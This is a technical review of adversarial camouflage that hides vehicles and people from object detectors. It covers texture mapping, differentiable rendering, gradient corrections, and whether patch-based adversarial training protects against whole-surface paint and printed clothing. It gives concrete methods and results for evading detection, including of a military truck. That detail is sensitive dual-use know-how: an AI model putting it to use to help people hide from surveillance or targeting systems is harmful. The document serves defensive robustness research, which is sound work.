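Zhou and colleagues applied their designs to scale models as printed stickers, so they changed the simulated surface material from car paint to one resembling the stickers.

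### One map for one vehicle, or one tile for many

An attacker can attach the pattern to the vehicle in two main ways. The first is a UV map, made by cutting open the surface of the vehicle's 3D model and flattening it into an image. Every triangle of the mesh has a place in this image, whose two coordinates are called U and V. Each point on the surface can have its own color, so the bonnet and the door can have different designs.

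But a UV map fits only the vehicle for which the attacker made it. Flattening a curved surface also stretches some parts and compresses others, as in a map of the globe. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, reduce this distortion by hand before the optimization. Starting from the center of each surface, they move the map's points outward until the 3D software shows as little stretching as possible. In videos of a 1:20 scale model covered with the printed pattern, the detector Faster R-CNN found the model in 9% of frames with the correction and 46% without it.

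The alternative is a small square tile that repeats over the whole vehicle. The simplest methods project it onto the car as if the surface were flat, which distorts the pattern on curves. Suryanto and colleagues use triplanar mapping, which projects the tile from three directions:

1. From a depth image, which gives the distance to each pixel, the software computes where each visible point of the vehicle lies in space.
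2. From neighboring points, it computes the direction that the surface faces.
3. It compares this direction with the three axes of space and chooses the closest one. The roof gets the tile from above, a door from the side and the grille from the front.
4. It divides the point's other two coordinates by the width of the tile and uses the remainders to look up the color.

If the tile is 50 centimeters wide and a point on the roof lies 170 centimeters along one axis and 60 along the other, dividing by the tile's width leaves remainders of 20 and 10 centimeters, and the point gets the color at that position in the tile. The calculation does not depend on the model of car. Suryanto and colleagues optimized one tile on five cars together, then tested it on five other cars, a truck and a bus.

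With a repeated tile, the attacker can't tailor the pattern to each part of the vehicle, because the same tile has to work on the door, the roof and the bonnet. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to repeated patterns on cloth, and argue that it is especially serious for cars, which look very different from the front and the side. The ACTIVE tile is also small, at 64 × 64 pixels, though earlier methods used only 16 × 16.

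Zhou and colleagues also object that the tile may end up in a different position on the real car than in the optimization. Suryanto and colleagues reduce this risk by randomly shifting and resizing the projected tile during optimization, so that the pattern doesn't depend on exact placement. A UV map avoids the problem if the attacker can wrap the printed pieces accurately.

For a defender, the difference between a tile and a UV map matters because it affects who could use the attack. The same tile could go on a fleet of different vehicles. A UV map must be redone for each vehicle type, but it can exploit that type's shape.

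### From CAMOU to TACO

When Zhang and colleagues developed CAMOU in 2018, they had no differentiable renderer for vehicles. They trained a second network, the clone, to predict the detector's score for a given pattern, and used the clone to optimize the pattern. The clone approximated the simulator and the detector together without producing an image, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, its predictions could differ from the score of a properly rendered car. A 2020 method searched for a tile with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, but there are so many possible color combinations that such a search rarely finds the best one.

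Differentiable renderers removed the need for a clone. DAS, an early method that used one, painted only the roof, bonnet and doors. FCA painted the whole body apart from glass, tires and lights. Wang and colleagues also extended DAS to the full surface to separate the effect of coverage from that of design. This lowered YOLOv5's share of correct detections from 73% to 61%, compared with 32% under FCA. Most of FCA's gain over the original DAS therefore came from the changed design, though the extra coverage helped. Similarly, Fraunhofer's patch patterns remained weak when spread over a person's clothes.

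FCA's renderer still lit the car with its own light source instead of the light in the scene, and it left out reflections and shadows. When Suryanto and colleagues moved the finished camouflage into Unreal Engine 4, the graphics engine behind CARLA, YOLOv3's AP for the car rose from 52 to 92. They found that reflections from the metallic body hid most of the pattern.

**Learned light.** DTA, an earlier method by Suryanto and colleagues, uses a network to imitate the light in the simulator. ACTIVE has a simpler version, in which the network receives an image of the car in plain gray and outputs two numbers for each pixel and color channel, a multiplier $m$ and an addition $a$. The painted pixel is then

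$$x = m\,T + a$$

On a door in shadow, $m$ might be 0.4, which darkens any paint by the same proportion. A bright reflection has a large $a$, which covers the pattern with white. Since the formula is differentiable, the attacker can optimize the texture through it. After training on only nine colors, the network rendered 50 unfamiliar ones almost as accurately as a network trained with five times as many images.

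DTA used the simple projection, and ACTIVE replaced it with triplanar mapping. ACTIVE also randomly changes the brightness, contrast and size of each finished image. Averaged over several versions of the loss, AP on YOLOv3 was 59 with neither addition, 46 with triplanar mapping alone, 41 with the random changes alone and 24 with both. Changing the loss affected AP much less.

RAUCA, the method of Zhou and colleagues, returns to the UV map and combines it with a learned lighting network. It also fixes a fault in the renderer that FCA used. That renderer converted the map into a separate block of colors for each triangle, and the gradient reached these blocks but not the map. FCA therefore optimized the blocks and converted them back into a map afterwards, which lost some accuracy. RAUCA extends the gradient to the map itself. At first this left many of the map's pixels as random noise, because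 the renderer read only the pixels near a point in a block. RAUCA now goes through every pixel of the map and spreads its color over the nearest points in the block.

To cover different weather, Zhou and colleagues rendered images with four heights of the sun and four densities of fog, from clear daylight to foggy night. They then removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed:

| Version | Average AP on six detectors |
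|---|---|
| Old renderer, varied weather | 20.1 |
| Learned light added | 9.1 |
| Gradient sent to the UV map as well | 8.2 |
| Complete renderer, but only one kind of weather | 23.3 |

The researchers stress accurate placement of the texture, but sending the gradient to the UV map added less than one point. Learned light added 11 points and the varied images added 15, though those images also differed in camera position and surface material. The map's accuracy may matter more on a real vehicle than in these tests, where a computer applied the texture perfectly.

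Dimitriu and colleagues moved from cars to the M923, a military truck, and from Unreal Engine 4 to the more realistic Unreal Engine 5. They painted only the body panels and the tarpaulin, which make up 1,282 of the 3D model's 24,784 triangles. The wheels, bumper and exhaust pipes kept their normal look, as they probably would on a real truck. For each view, their lighting network receives a rough rendering of the painted truck, a depth map and an image of the same truck in gray, which shows where the shadows fall. They present the gray truck as an innovation, though ACTIVE also starts from a gray car and RAUCA from a white one. To prepare the network for unusual paint, they trained it on 3,250 textures, including noise and paintings by Van Gogh.

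Their optimized paint also unexpectedly caused YOLOv8 to sometimes report nonexistent objects next to the truck, probably because detectors use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. These false alarms could be a drawback for someone hiding a truck, since they still draw attention to the spot.

### Gradients that disappear or conflict

By 2025, researchers were also looking for faults in the optimization. A car at three times the distance fills about a ninth as many pixels, so each rendered image uses only scattered points of the texture, and the points between them get no gradient. Distant views therefore change the pattern in isolated dots, while close views change whole areas.

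When a point on the texture has no gradient, Liang and colleagues copy the gradient from the nearest point that has one, as long as the two points lie within a set distance. If this distance is too large, the copying spreads changes into unrelated parts of the texture.

Different viewpoints can also pull the same color in opposite directions. Liang and colleagues sort the gradients from a batch of views by their loss, so that the views in which the car is easiest to detect come first. They then remove from each later gradient whatever it shares with the earlier ones. For two views with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$:

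$$g_2^{\perp}=g_2-\frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1$$

For example, if the harder view has gradient $g_1=(2,0)$ and the other view has $g_2=(-1,1)$, the ordinary average is $(0.5,\,0.5)$, so $g_2$ cancels half of $g_1$'s contribution. The correction removes only the part of $g_2$ that conflicts with $g_1$, which leaves $g_2^{\perp}=(0,1)$. The average is then $(1,\,0.5)$, which includes the harder view's full contribution.

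Both corrections lowered AP, on YOLOv3 and on a detector that Liang and colleagues had not used in the optimization:

| Optimization | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Without corrections | 11.8 | 41.0 |
| Conflicts removed | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gradients copied | 3.5 | 18.3 |
| Both | 2.2 | 14.6 |

The two corrections together add less than a quarter to the computing time. This matters to defenders because they may underestimate what an attacker can do if they test with an older attack. The paint's coverage and the detector stayed the same from the first row to the last.

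### More realistic images

Liu and colleagues used two renderers to make their images more realistic. A physically based renderer calculates how light behaves on surfaces, so its images are convincing, but it provides no gradients. A differentiable renderer provides gradients but simplifies the light. Their method, PAV-Camou, renders the scene and the unpainted parts of the car with the first and the painted parts with the second, then joins the two images with a mask. Faster R-CNN found their scale model in 9% of video frames when they used both renderers, and in 50% when they used only the differentiable one.

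The weakness is that the paint is rendered without direct light. Random changes in brightness and contrast replace real highlights and shadows on the panels that matter most.

R-PGA does away with the mesh and builds its model from photographs by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids. Each has a center $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ for its size and orientation, and fades with distance from its center:

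$$g(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\Big)$$

The software makes an image by projecting the ellipsoids onto the image plane and blending their colors. It adjusts the ellipsoids until the rendered images match the photographs. The process is fast and differentiable, and the resulting model is more realistic than a simulator's. A few photographs from different sides are enough to start with.

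In ordinary Gaussian splatting, the color of an ellipsoid can change with the viewing direction to reproduce reflections. During an attack, the optimization can therefore give the same spot one color from the front and another from the side, which no normal paint can do. To prevent this, Lou and colleagues store the surface color separately from its roughness, metallic quality and orientation, and calculate the lighting afterwards. The surface color then stays the same from every side, and the attacker can also vary the lighting during the optimization.

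R-PGA also addresses a problem with using an average in the objective, which can hide conditions in which the camouflage fails. Suppose that a detector finds a car in only 5% of images from each of 19 directions, but in 80% of images from a twentieth. The average is about 9%, which looks like a success even though the detector usually finds the car from the twentieth direction. R-PGA therefore searches for the conditions in which the paint works worst and concentrates on improving it there. Adversarial training does the same for the detector, searching for the attacks that fool it most and training it on those.

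### Which methods model the vehicle's shape

Almost all these methods need some form of three-dimensional geometry, though not always a mesh:

| Method | Form of the pattern | Source of the shape |
|---|---|---|
| CAMOU | repeated tile | simulator, imitated by the clone |
| FCA | colors for each triangle | mesh |
| DTA | repeated tile | simple projection |
| ACTIVE | repeated tile | depth images |
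| RAUCA, TACO, PAV-Camou | UV map | mesh |
| Liang and colleagues | UV map | mesh |
| R-PGA | colors of the ellipsoids | photographs |
| Image editing | separate for each image | none |

Image-editing models can repaint a vehicle directly in a photograph, without any model of its shape. R-PGA uses a related technique, but only for the background. After the renderer changes the light on the car, an image-translation network adjusts the street behind it to match. This step needs no model of the street's shape because the attacker never has to build the street.

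The paint on a car has to be the same from every angle. If an attacker edits a front view and a side view separately, the wing may have a different pattern in each, and nobody could paint a car to match both. Such images could still be useful for training a detector on unfamiliar surfaces, but a successful attack with them would be weak evidence that real paint could work from every side.

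## Why robustness to patches may not carry over

Adversarial training on patches could fail against whole-vehicle camouflage because the training never included changes of that kind, and because the detector may learn strategies that only work against patches. Neither argument proves that the training will fail, and there are good reasons to expect some of the protection to carry over.

### No upper limit on the loss

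Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, treat the problem in general terms. Let $S(x)$ be the set of images that the attacker simulated in training can make from an image $x$, and let $T(x)$ be the set that the real attacker can make. Adversarial training minimizes $L_S(f)$, which is the worst-case loss of a network $f$ on $S(x)$, averaged over images $x$. $L_T(f)$ is the same average for $T(x)$. If every image in $T(x)$ is also in $S(x)$, then $L_T\le L_S$, because a maximum over fewer options cannot be higher, and good results in training carry over. If $T(x)$ instead contains all of $S(x)$ and more, we know only that $L_T\ge L_S$, which puts no upper limit on the loss against the real attacker.

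Someone who can repaint a whole car can also paint a single square on the door, so the possible paint jobs include painted patches and a great deal more. (Patch training also includes a few things that paint cannot do, such as a pattern pasted partly onto the road, so strictly speaking neither set contains the other. The guarantee needs $T$ to lie inside $S$, so it is missing either way.)

Suppose a toy detector divides a car into ten regions and adds up the evidence from them. A region in ordinary paint counts +1, and one with an adversarial pattern counts −1. The detector reports a car if the total is above zero. A patch covers at most two regions, so the total is at least 8 − 2 = 6 and the detector always finds the car. If the adversarial pattern covers five regions, the total is 0 and the detector misses the car. If it covers all ten, the total is −10. A second detector that uses only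 the car's outline finds the car under every patch and every paint job. Both detectors have perfect patch scores, so a defender cannot tell them apart with a patch test.

Dai and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the training set does limit the loss. They measure how far an attacker can move a network's features $h(x)$, the numbers it computes from an image before making its final decision:

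$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

Here $N$ stands for either set. If the features move little across $T$, the gap between $L_T$ and $L_S$ is small. But the defender can only measure movement across $S$, so they need a rule that relates it to movement across $T$. If $S$ contains only the unaltered image, no such rule exists, because $V(h,S)$ is zero for every network, however much its features move across $T$. Dai and colleagues prove that a rule exists for linear features and noise of limited size.

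If a detector were linear, limiting the effect of each patch would also limit the effect of a full paint job. Suppose six patches cover the car and no patch, wherever it sits, can lower the score by more than $v$. A full paint job of the same strength could then lower the score by at most $6v$. Real detectors aren't linear, so the effects don't simply add up and this limit may not hold. The detector learned to resist each patch on cars whose remaining surface had ordinary paint, but the sixth patch would go on a car already mostly covered by the other five.

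### How much of the car a training patch covers

PBCAT's patches are squares with a side of $s=\tfrac{\sqrt2}{5}\sqrt{w^2+h^2}$, where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the object's bounding box. Their share of the box is therefore

$$\frac{s^2}{wh}=\frac{0.08\,(w^2+h^2)}{wh}=0.08\left(\frac{w}{h}+\frac{h}{w}\right)$$

PBCAT then drops half of the sub-patches, which halves the share.

| Shape of the box (width : height) | Whole square | Half the sub-patches |
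|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1, such as a car from the front | 16% | 8% |
| 5 : 2, such as a car from the side | 23% | 12% |
| 1 : 3, such as a standing person | 27% | 13% |

These are shares of the box, which also contains some background. If the painted panels fill 60% of the box in a side view (an assumed figure), whole-vehicle paint covers about two and a half times the area of the full square and five times the area of the half that PBCAT keeps. Part of the patch may also fall outside the car. In a 5:2 box, the square is about three quarters as tall as the box, so it extends past the top or bottom if its center is more than 12% of the box's height above or below the middle.

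A developer can't close the gap between patches and whole-vehicle camouflage just by training on larger patches. Doubling the width of the square would raise its share to 64% of a square box and 93% of a 5:2 box, but it made Li and colleagues' detector less robust even against patches.

The other difference is how much the color can change. PBCAT limits the patch to a change of 64 out of 255 levels, so white bodywork with a value of 230 can drop only to 166, a light gray, whereas black paint might take it to 10. From 230, the patch can reach 90 of the 256 levels in each of the three color channels, which together make up about 4% of all possible colors. Outside the patch, the faint noise can only move the same pixel to between 226 and 234.

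Developers can choose the limit on patch strength. Li and colleagues' general formula allows changes up to the full brightness range. Using that full range would make the training patches as strong as printed ones, but they would still leave most of the car in ordinary paint.

### Habits that only work against patches

During patch training, a detector can reduce its loss by relying on the parts of the vehicle that the patch leaves uncovered. Because the patch moves around, the detector cannot depend on the bonnet or the wheels alone and must learn to use whatever is visible. ARMOR's results with random squares fit this explanation.

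A detector trained on adversarial patches can learn to rely on the uncovered parts of the car and to discount a small area that looks unlike its surroundings. Both help as long as most of the car looks normal. When the pattern covers the whole body, the detector has no ordinary panels to rely on, and discounting the strange-looking area means ignoring the entire car.

Relying on many cues may even make a detector vulnerable to changes that affect all of them slightly. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple classification task in which the answer $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ most of the time. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

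With $d=10{,}000$, $\eta=0.02$ and $y=+1$, the sum of the weak features averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time. An attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can flip $x_0$ from +1 to −1, but can lower the sum only from 200 to 198, which barely affects the accuracy of a classifier that uses the sum. Another attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.04, which is much smaller than the normal spread. This attacker cannot flip $x_0$, but can lower the average sum by 400, to −200, making the same classifier wrong about 98% of the time.

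Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can do better than guessing on average against the two attacks. The concentrated attack is a bit like a patch, and the faint one spreads over the whole input, as paint does. Camouflage can be both widespread and strong, so neither classifier in the example would be safe from a similar attack. The comparison is loose, because Tramèr and Boneh say such distributions are much simpler than real data, and a photograph of a car offers more than two kinds of evidence.

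### From the side and from behind

The visible width of a flat poster shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, to half at 60 degrees from head-on and about a sixth at 80 degrees. When a camera circles a car, its view of a poster on one door is within 60 degrees of head-on for a third of the circle and blocked for half of it, while some of the paint on a fully painted car is visible from every angle.

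*Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues, 2023) measures how much less effective a flat patch is when it has to fool three cameras on the front of a car at once. The extra cameras gave some protection against an older attack, but optimizing the patch over many rendered camera positions made it 11% more effective and reduced that protection. The paper also describes an attack by Hoory and colleagues, who mounted screens on a car and changed the patch according to the camera's position. Attackers can therefore recover some of the effectiveness that a flat patch loses at an angle, but not in views where the patch is out of sight.

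*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) optimized textures for objects that a robot arm handles, averaging over sampled views, and caused up to 96.7% of tasks to fail. The researchers argue that a pattern bound to an object's surface keeps working as the object and camera move. Because they attacked a network that controls a robot arm, the result supports this general point about surfaces more than any specific figure for cars.

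Camera angle matters less for patch training than for field tests. PBCAT pastes its patches facing the camera in every training image, so they never look narrower, as a printed patch does when seen from the side. A field test that photographs the patch mostly from the side will therefore make any defense look effective. Zheng and colleagues' defenses did considerably worse when the camera faced the patch.

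### Reasons to expect some protection

In one respect, training prepares the detector for a stronger opponent than a painted car. PBCAT computes a new patch for every object in every image, while a car has one coat of paint for all of them. With $\tau$ for the pattern and $c$ for the viewing conditions,

$$\max_{\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_c\big[\ell(\tau,c)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_{\tau}\ \ell(\tau,c)\Big]$$

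The left side is the damage from the best single pattern, and the right side is the damage if the attacker could repaint the car for every photograph. Suppose one pattern on a door hides the car in 80% of images in sunlight and 20% in shade, and another does the reverse. If these are the only two patterns and sun and shade are equally common, either pattern alone succeeds in 50% of images, while an attacker who could switch between them would succeed in 80%. Hingun and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on road signs. Against a hardened detector, patches made for each individual sign succeeded three times as often as patches shared by all signs of a type.

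It is less clear how much this helps with cars. The front and side of a car are different panels, so an attacker can give them different patterns, and the restriction applies only where one panel has to work in several conditions. The inequality also offers protection only if its right-hand side is small, and patch training doesn't ensure that when $\tau$ can cover the whole car.

Printing and lighting weaken the camouflage further. Li and colleagues argue that physical attacks usually succeed more often in digital tests than in the real world, so a defense that passes digital tests should do at least as well outdoors. In one case, reflections alone removed most of FCA's effect. But these factors weaken attacks on all detectors, hardened or not, and newer methods account for lighting when optimizing the camouflage.

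Paint also leaves the car's outline and shadow unchanged, and most attackers don't cover the windows, tires or lights. A detector that relied on these features would be hard to fool with color. Ordinary detectors don't seem to rely on them enough, since TACO reduced YOLOv8's AP for a truck to 1.9 without painting its wheels or bumper. Patch training might increase a detector's reliance on shape, because a patch in the middle of the car hides bodywork but leaves most of the outline visible. It might equally teach the detector to use whichever panels are still uncovered, and either change would improve its score on a patch test.

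Finally, patches and whole-surface patterns may share a feature that a detector can learn. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) optimized five patches and five clothing textures against Faster R-CNN and compared them with 16 pieces of ordinary photographs. They used a wavelet transform, which measures how strongly neighboring areas of an image differ, from single pixels up to larger and larger blocks. Both kinds of attack had much stronger contrasts than the ordinary pieces at the five finest of six scales.

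A detector that learned to ignore such contrasts in patches might also ignore them in paint. But the sample is small, and the clothing texture had bold repeated shapes, whereas attackers who paint vehicles often smooth the texture. Zhang and colleagues also note that the same pattern appears at a different scale when the camera moves away, and that patch-finding software has trouble locating a pattern that spreads over the whole object.

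### Transfer between other kinds of attack

Researchers have studied transfer between attack types mostly on image classifiers, with mixed results. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on five types of change, including faint noise, elastic warping and altered JPEG compression, and tested each network against every type at a range of strengths. Training on strong warping improved robustness to strong warping but reduced it against all the other types. Training on noise with a limit on its total size (L2 noise) gave slightly less protection against noise with a limit on the change to each pixel (L-infinity noise) than training on L-infinity noise itself, but more protection against everything else.

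They also warn that testing at a single attack strength can mislead, because robustness can seem to transfer when the attack is too weak. A test with faint or badly optimized camouflage would have the same flaw.

A follow-up by the same group, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), tested networks on six attacks they had not been trained on, including artificial fog, snow and stripe patterns. A score of 100 means that the network did as well as one trained on that attack. The limits are in brightness levels out of 255.

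| Training | Score against l-infinity noise | Average score against the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Noise up to 4 levels | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Noise up to 8 levels | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Noise up to 16 levels | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Noise up to 32 levels | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on faint noise transferred some robustness to unseen attacks, tripling the score against them, but that score was still less than half of what training on those attacks would have achieved. Training on stronger noise raised the score against noise but lowered the scores against the other attacks. A developer who tuned a detector only for its patch score could likewise make it less robust to camouflage without noticing.

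Transfer can vary just as much within a single network. Dai and colleagues trained a network on L2 noise, and it classified 66.7% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy was still 66.5% when the attacker could also shift the colors slightly, but 0.8% when the attacker could instead bend the image slightly. Adding a training penalty on how far the features moved raised accuracy under bending to 34.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.5% to 85.2%. The color shifts were too subtle for people to notice, so the color result may not carry over to paint.

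Outside image recognition, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares faint changes to every pixel of an image-like input with a few structural changes to the program. Training on the structural changes gave no protection against the faint ones, and training on the faint changes helped only inconsistently against the structural ones.

The closest evidence on transfer between patches and paint comes from Li and colleagues' tests on object detectors. Training on faint noise alone raised AP under AdvPatch on Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR but lowered it on FCOS. So robustness to noise can transfer to patches, but we can't assume it will on every detector.

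If transfer fails, a developer can train on several kinds of attack together. Tramèr and Boneh tried training on the worst attack for each image and training on all of them. With the first method, error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for networks trained on one attack each. A network for handwritten digits, trained on three kinds of noise, did much worse. It seemed robust until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that don't need gradients, which cut its accuracy to 52%. The training had made the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the weakness. PBCAT also trains jointly, combining patches and noise in the same image, but it doesn't cover strong changes over the whole surface.

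### What experiments can test

These arguments lead to different predictions. To test them, researchers need two detectors with the same architecture, one adversarially trained on patches and one trained normally, and paint optimized separately against each.

| Test | Result if protection carries over | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the pattern from one panel to the whole body, optimizing again at each size | The patch-trained detector keeps its lead at every size | The lead shrinks as the last ordinary panels disappear |
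| Cover the car in a random pattern | The patch-trained detector loses no more AP than the ordinary one | It loses more, because it has learned to discount unusual surfaces |
| Train on patches alone, on faint noise alone, and on both | Patches alone already help against paint | Paint remains effective unless training also changes the rest of the surface |
| Use transferred paint, then adaptive paint | The lead survives both | The lead disappears under adaptive paint |
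| Hide the outline of a painted car | AP drops sharply, because the detector was using the shape | AP was already low, so little changes |

The last test covers only one way that patch training could protect a detector. A detector could also resist paint by ignoring the contrasts that paint and patches share, and hiding the vehicle's outline would then matter less. Researchers could check this by optimizing smooth paint and high-contrast paint separately and comparing how much patch training helps against each.

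## Tests of patch defenses against adversarial clothing

Researchers have run close equivalents of several of these tests on people in patterned clothes. A shirt and trousers cover most of the body, as paint covers most of a car, and a camera sees part of the pattern from every side. Attackers also optimize many of the patterns on rendered 3D models, as they do for vehicles. The clothing tests are especially useful here because some of the detectors were trained or otherwise protected against patches.

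Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, measured how much coverage alone can add to an attack. They took patterns from existing patch attacks and repeated each one over the clothes of a rendered person, without optimizing it again. Against an undefended YOLOv5, this raised the attack success rate (ASR) of AdvPatch from 12.6% to 62.1%, and that of T-SEA from 41.2% to 94.6%. A single AdvPatch square did no better than random camouflage, which had an ASR of 12.8%. Fraunhofer's patch patterns stayed weak when spread over clothes, perhaps because they had to use a few fixed camouflage colors.

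### Wider patches

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested Feature Norm Clip (FNC) against larger patches. FNC caps unusually strong signals inside the network because adversarial patches tend to produce them, and it makes no assumption about patch size. They pasted AdvPatch squares onto people in the Inria photographs, optimizing some on the undefended Faster R-CNN and others on the same detector with FNC.

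At the usual size, FNC kept AP above 53 against both kinds of patch, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. As the researchers widened the patch in steps, AP stayed above 60 against patches made for the undefended detector but dropped quickly against adaptive ones. At 1.5 times the original width, the detector with FNC did no better than the one without it. If a person's bounding box is three times as tall as it is wide, this widening increases the patch from 13% to 30% of the box, still far less than a full set of clothes would cover.

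l-infinity adversarial training seems to have the same problem. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested it on Faster R-CNN against AdvPatch and against AdvTshirt, which puts a larger patch on a shirt and imitates the way cloth deforms. Under AdvPatch, the training raised AP from 37.0 to 55.5. Under AdvTshirt, it raised AP only from 8.9 to 9.6. The two attacks differ in more than size, but a defender who tested only the smaller patch would have expected a gain of 18 points and got less than one.

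### Nine defenses against one texture

A person can't easily carry a board larger than their body, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues moved on to clothes. Their attack, Texture3D, optimizes every pixel of the UV map for a shirt and trousers on a three-dimensional model of a person. It includes a smoothness term but doesn't require the pattern to repeat or look like camouflage. During optimization, the software bends the pattern at random to imitate folds and shifts its position on the body, because the same shirt sits differently on different people. The researchers used 376 background images to optimize the texture and another 130 to test it.

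The tests covered nine defenses on Faster R-CNN and FCOS. LGS, IDBD, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard look for suspicious areas in the image and suppress or remove them. FNC and APE dampen unusual signals inside the network. UDF surrounds the image with a border optimized to counteract patches. The ninth is l-infinity adversarial training, with noise of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255.

None of the nine defenses is patch-based adversarial training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues write that they knew of no adversarial training method designed to protect detectors against physical attacks, and PBCAT is not in their comparison. UDF comes closest, because its developers optimized the border and the attacking patch together, in a procedure similar to adversarial training. But UDF is a poor test of whether patch robustness carries over to clothes, because in Li and colleagues' patch test a detector with UDF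 had an AP of only 19.3, well below that of the undefended detector.

As a control, Zhang, Hu and colleagues dressed the rendered person in a random pattern. The undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.5, so covering the body in an unfamiliar pattern did little harm by itself. With the optimized texture, its AP was 0.03. With SAC, AP was only 48.5 even in the control, presumably because SAC erased the harmless clothes along with much of the person wearing them.

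In the random-pattern control, l-infinity training did not make the detectors discount unusual surfaces, which is a concern with hardened detectors. The trained Faster R-CNN scored 93.7 with the random pattern, and the trained FCOS scored 91.6, compared with 63.7 for the ordinary FCOS. Patch training could still have this effect, because it trains the detector against bold patterns rather than faint noise.

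Seven of the defenses failed against the texture made for the undefended detector, so the attacker didn't need to know about them. Their APs on Faster R-CNN were 5.3 or less. FNC and l-infinity training did better, so the researchers optimized a new texture against each. The table shows the AP of three versions of Faster R-CNN against each texture.

| Version of Faster R-CNN | Texture made for the undefended version | Texture made for the FNC version | Texture made for the l-infinity version |
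|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.03 | 1.94 | 4.40 |
| FNC | 7.59 | 0.91 | 22.30 |
| l-infinity training | 62.65 | 69.12 | 5.97 |

With l-infinity training, AP was 62.65 against the transferred texture and 5.97 against the adaptive one. FCOS with the same training had an AP of 5.24 against an adaptive texture. The training changed which patterns fool the detector, but it didn't make such patterns hard to find.

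Textures also transferred better in one direction than the other. A texture made for the undefended detector did much less damage to the l-infinity version, whereas a texture made for the l-infinity version reduced the undefended detector's AP to 4.4. An attacker who doesn't know whether a detector is hardened would therefore do better to optimize against a hardened one. It is less clear how well this works if the attacker has to train a substitute, because the researchers did not test textures on a second detector with l-infinity training. Li and colleagues tested transfer between their three PBCAT detectors only with patches, and the transferred patches did less damage than patches made for the target detector.

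### Printed clothes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues printed their textures on cloth and had it tailored into shirts and trousers. Two people aged 22 and 28 wore the clothes and turned in a circle 4 meters from a camera. An attack on a video frame counted as a success if the detector drew no "person" box with both confidence and IoU above 0.5. All the published success rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests each is based on 128 frames.

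One set of clothes had a texture made for the undefended Faster R-CNN. The researchers optimized another, the ensemble set, against the undefended, FNC and l-infinity versions together. The table gives the ASR for both sets.

| Defense | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Ensemble clothes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| l-infinity training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
| IDBD | 25.0% | 69.5% |
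| UDF | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| APE | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| SAC | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| FNC | 95.3% | 98.4% |

The ensemble clothes had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 64.84% against all nine defenses, although the researchers had optimized them against only two. Clothes made specifically for the l-infinity version did even better against it. The hardened detector missed the person in about 98 of 128 frames (an ASR of 76.56%), compared with about 7 frames (5.47%) for clothes made for the undefended detector.

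The attack success rate with SAC or NAPGuard was exactly the same as with no defense, for these two sets and two others. Each defense uses a network trained to find patches, which probably found none on the clothes.

The printed clothes also changed the ranking of the defenses. In rendered images, Jedi had the best AP against the ensemble texture, at 17.2, but four other defenses did better against the printed version. The researchers suspect that Jedi did well in the digital test because the rendered images were less realistic than photographs. LGS and IDBD failed in the digital test against the texture made for the undefended detector, but they stopped most attacks that used the printed version. The digital test didn't predict Jedi's rank among these defenses, although Li and colleagues may be right that digital tests are enough on average.

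Most defenses did best when the person stood sideways, with less of the pattern visible. When the person faced the camera, the ensemble clothes had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% against all nine defenses. Averaged over all angles, the ASR fell with distance for seven of the defenses, but not for Jedi or l-infinity training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the l-infinity result to the trained detector's weakness at finding small objects.

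### PBCAT against AdvTexture and AdvCaT

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on patch-based training. They tested PBCAT, which combines patches with faint noise, against two clothing attacks not used in its training. AdvTexture, from *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), repeats a pattern across the cloth so that cameras at different angles all capture some of it. AdvCaT produces patterns in four camouflage colors. For both attacks, Li and colleagues rendered a person in front of the same kind of street and indoor backgrounds as in the Texture3D test and optimized the clothes against each defended detector.

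On people in ordinary clothes, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 86.4, while the versions defended by l-infinity adversarial training and by PBCAT both had 92.5. The table shows AP under attack.

| Detector and attack | Undefended | l-infinity training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, AdvTexture | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
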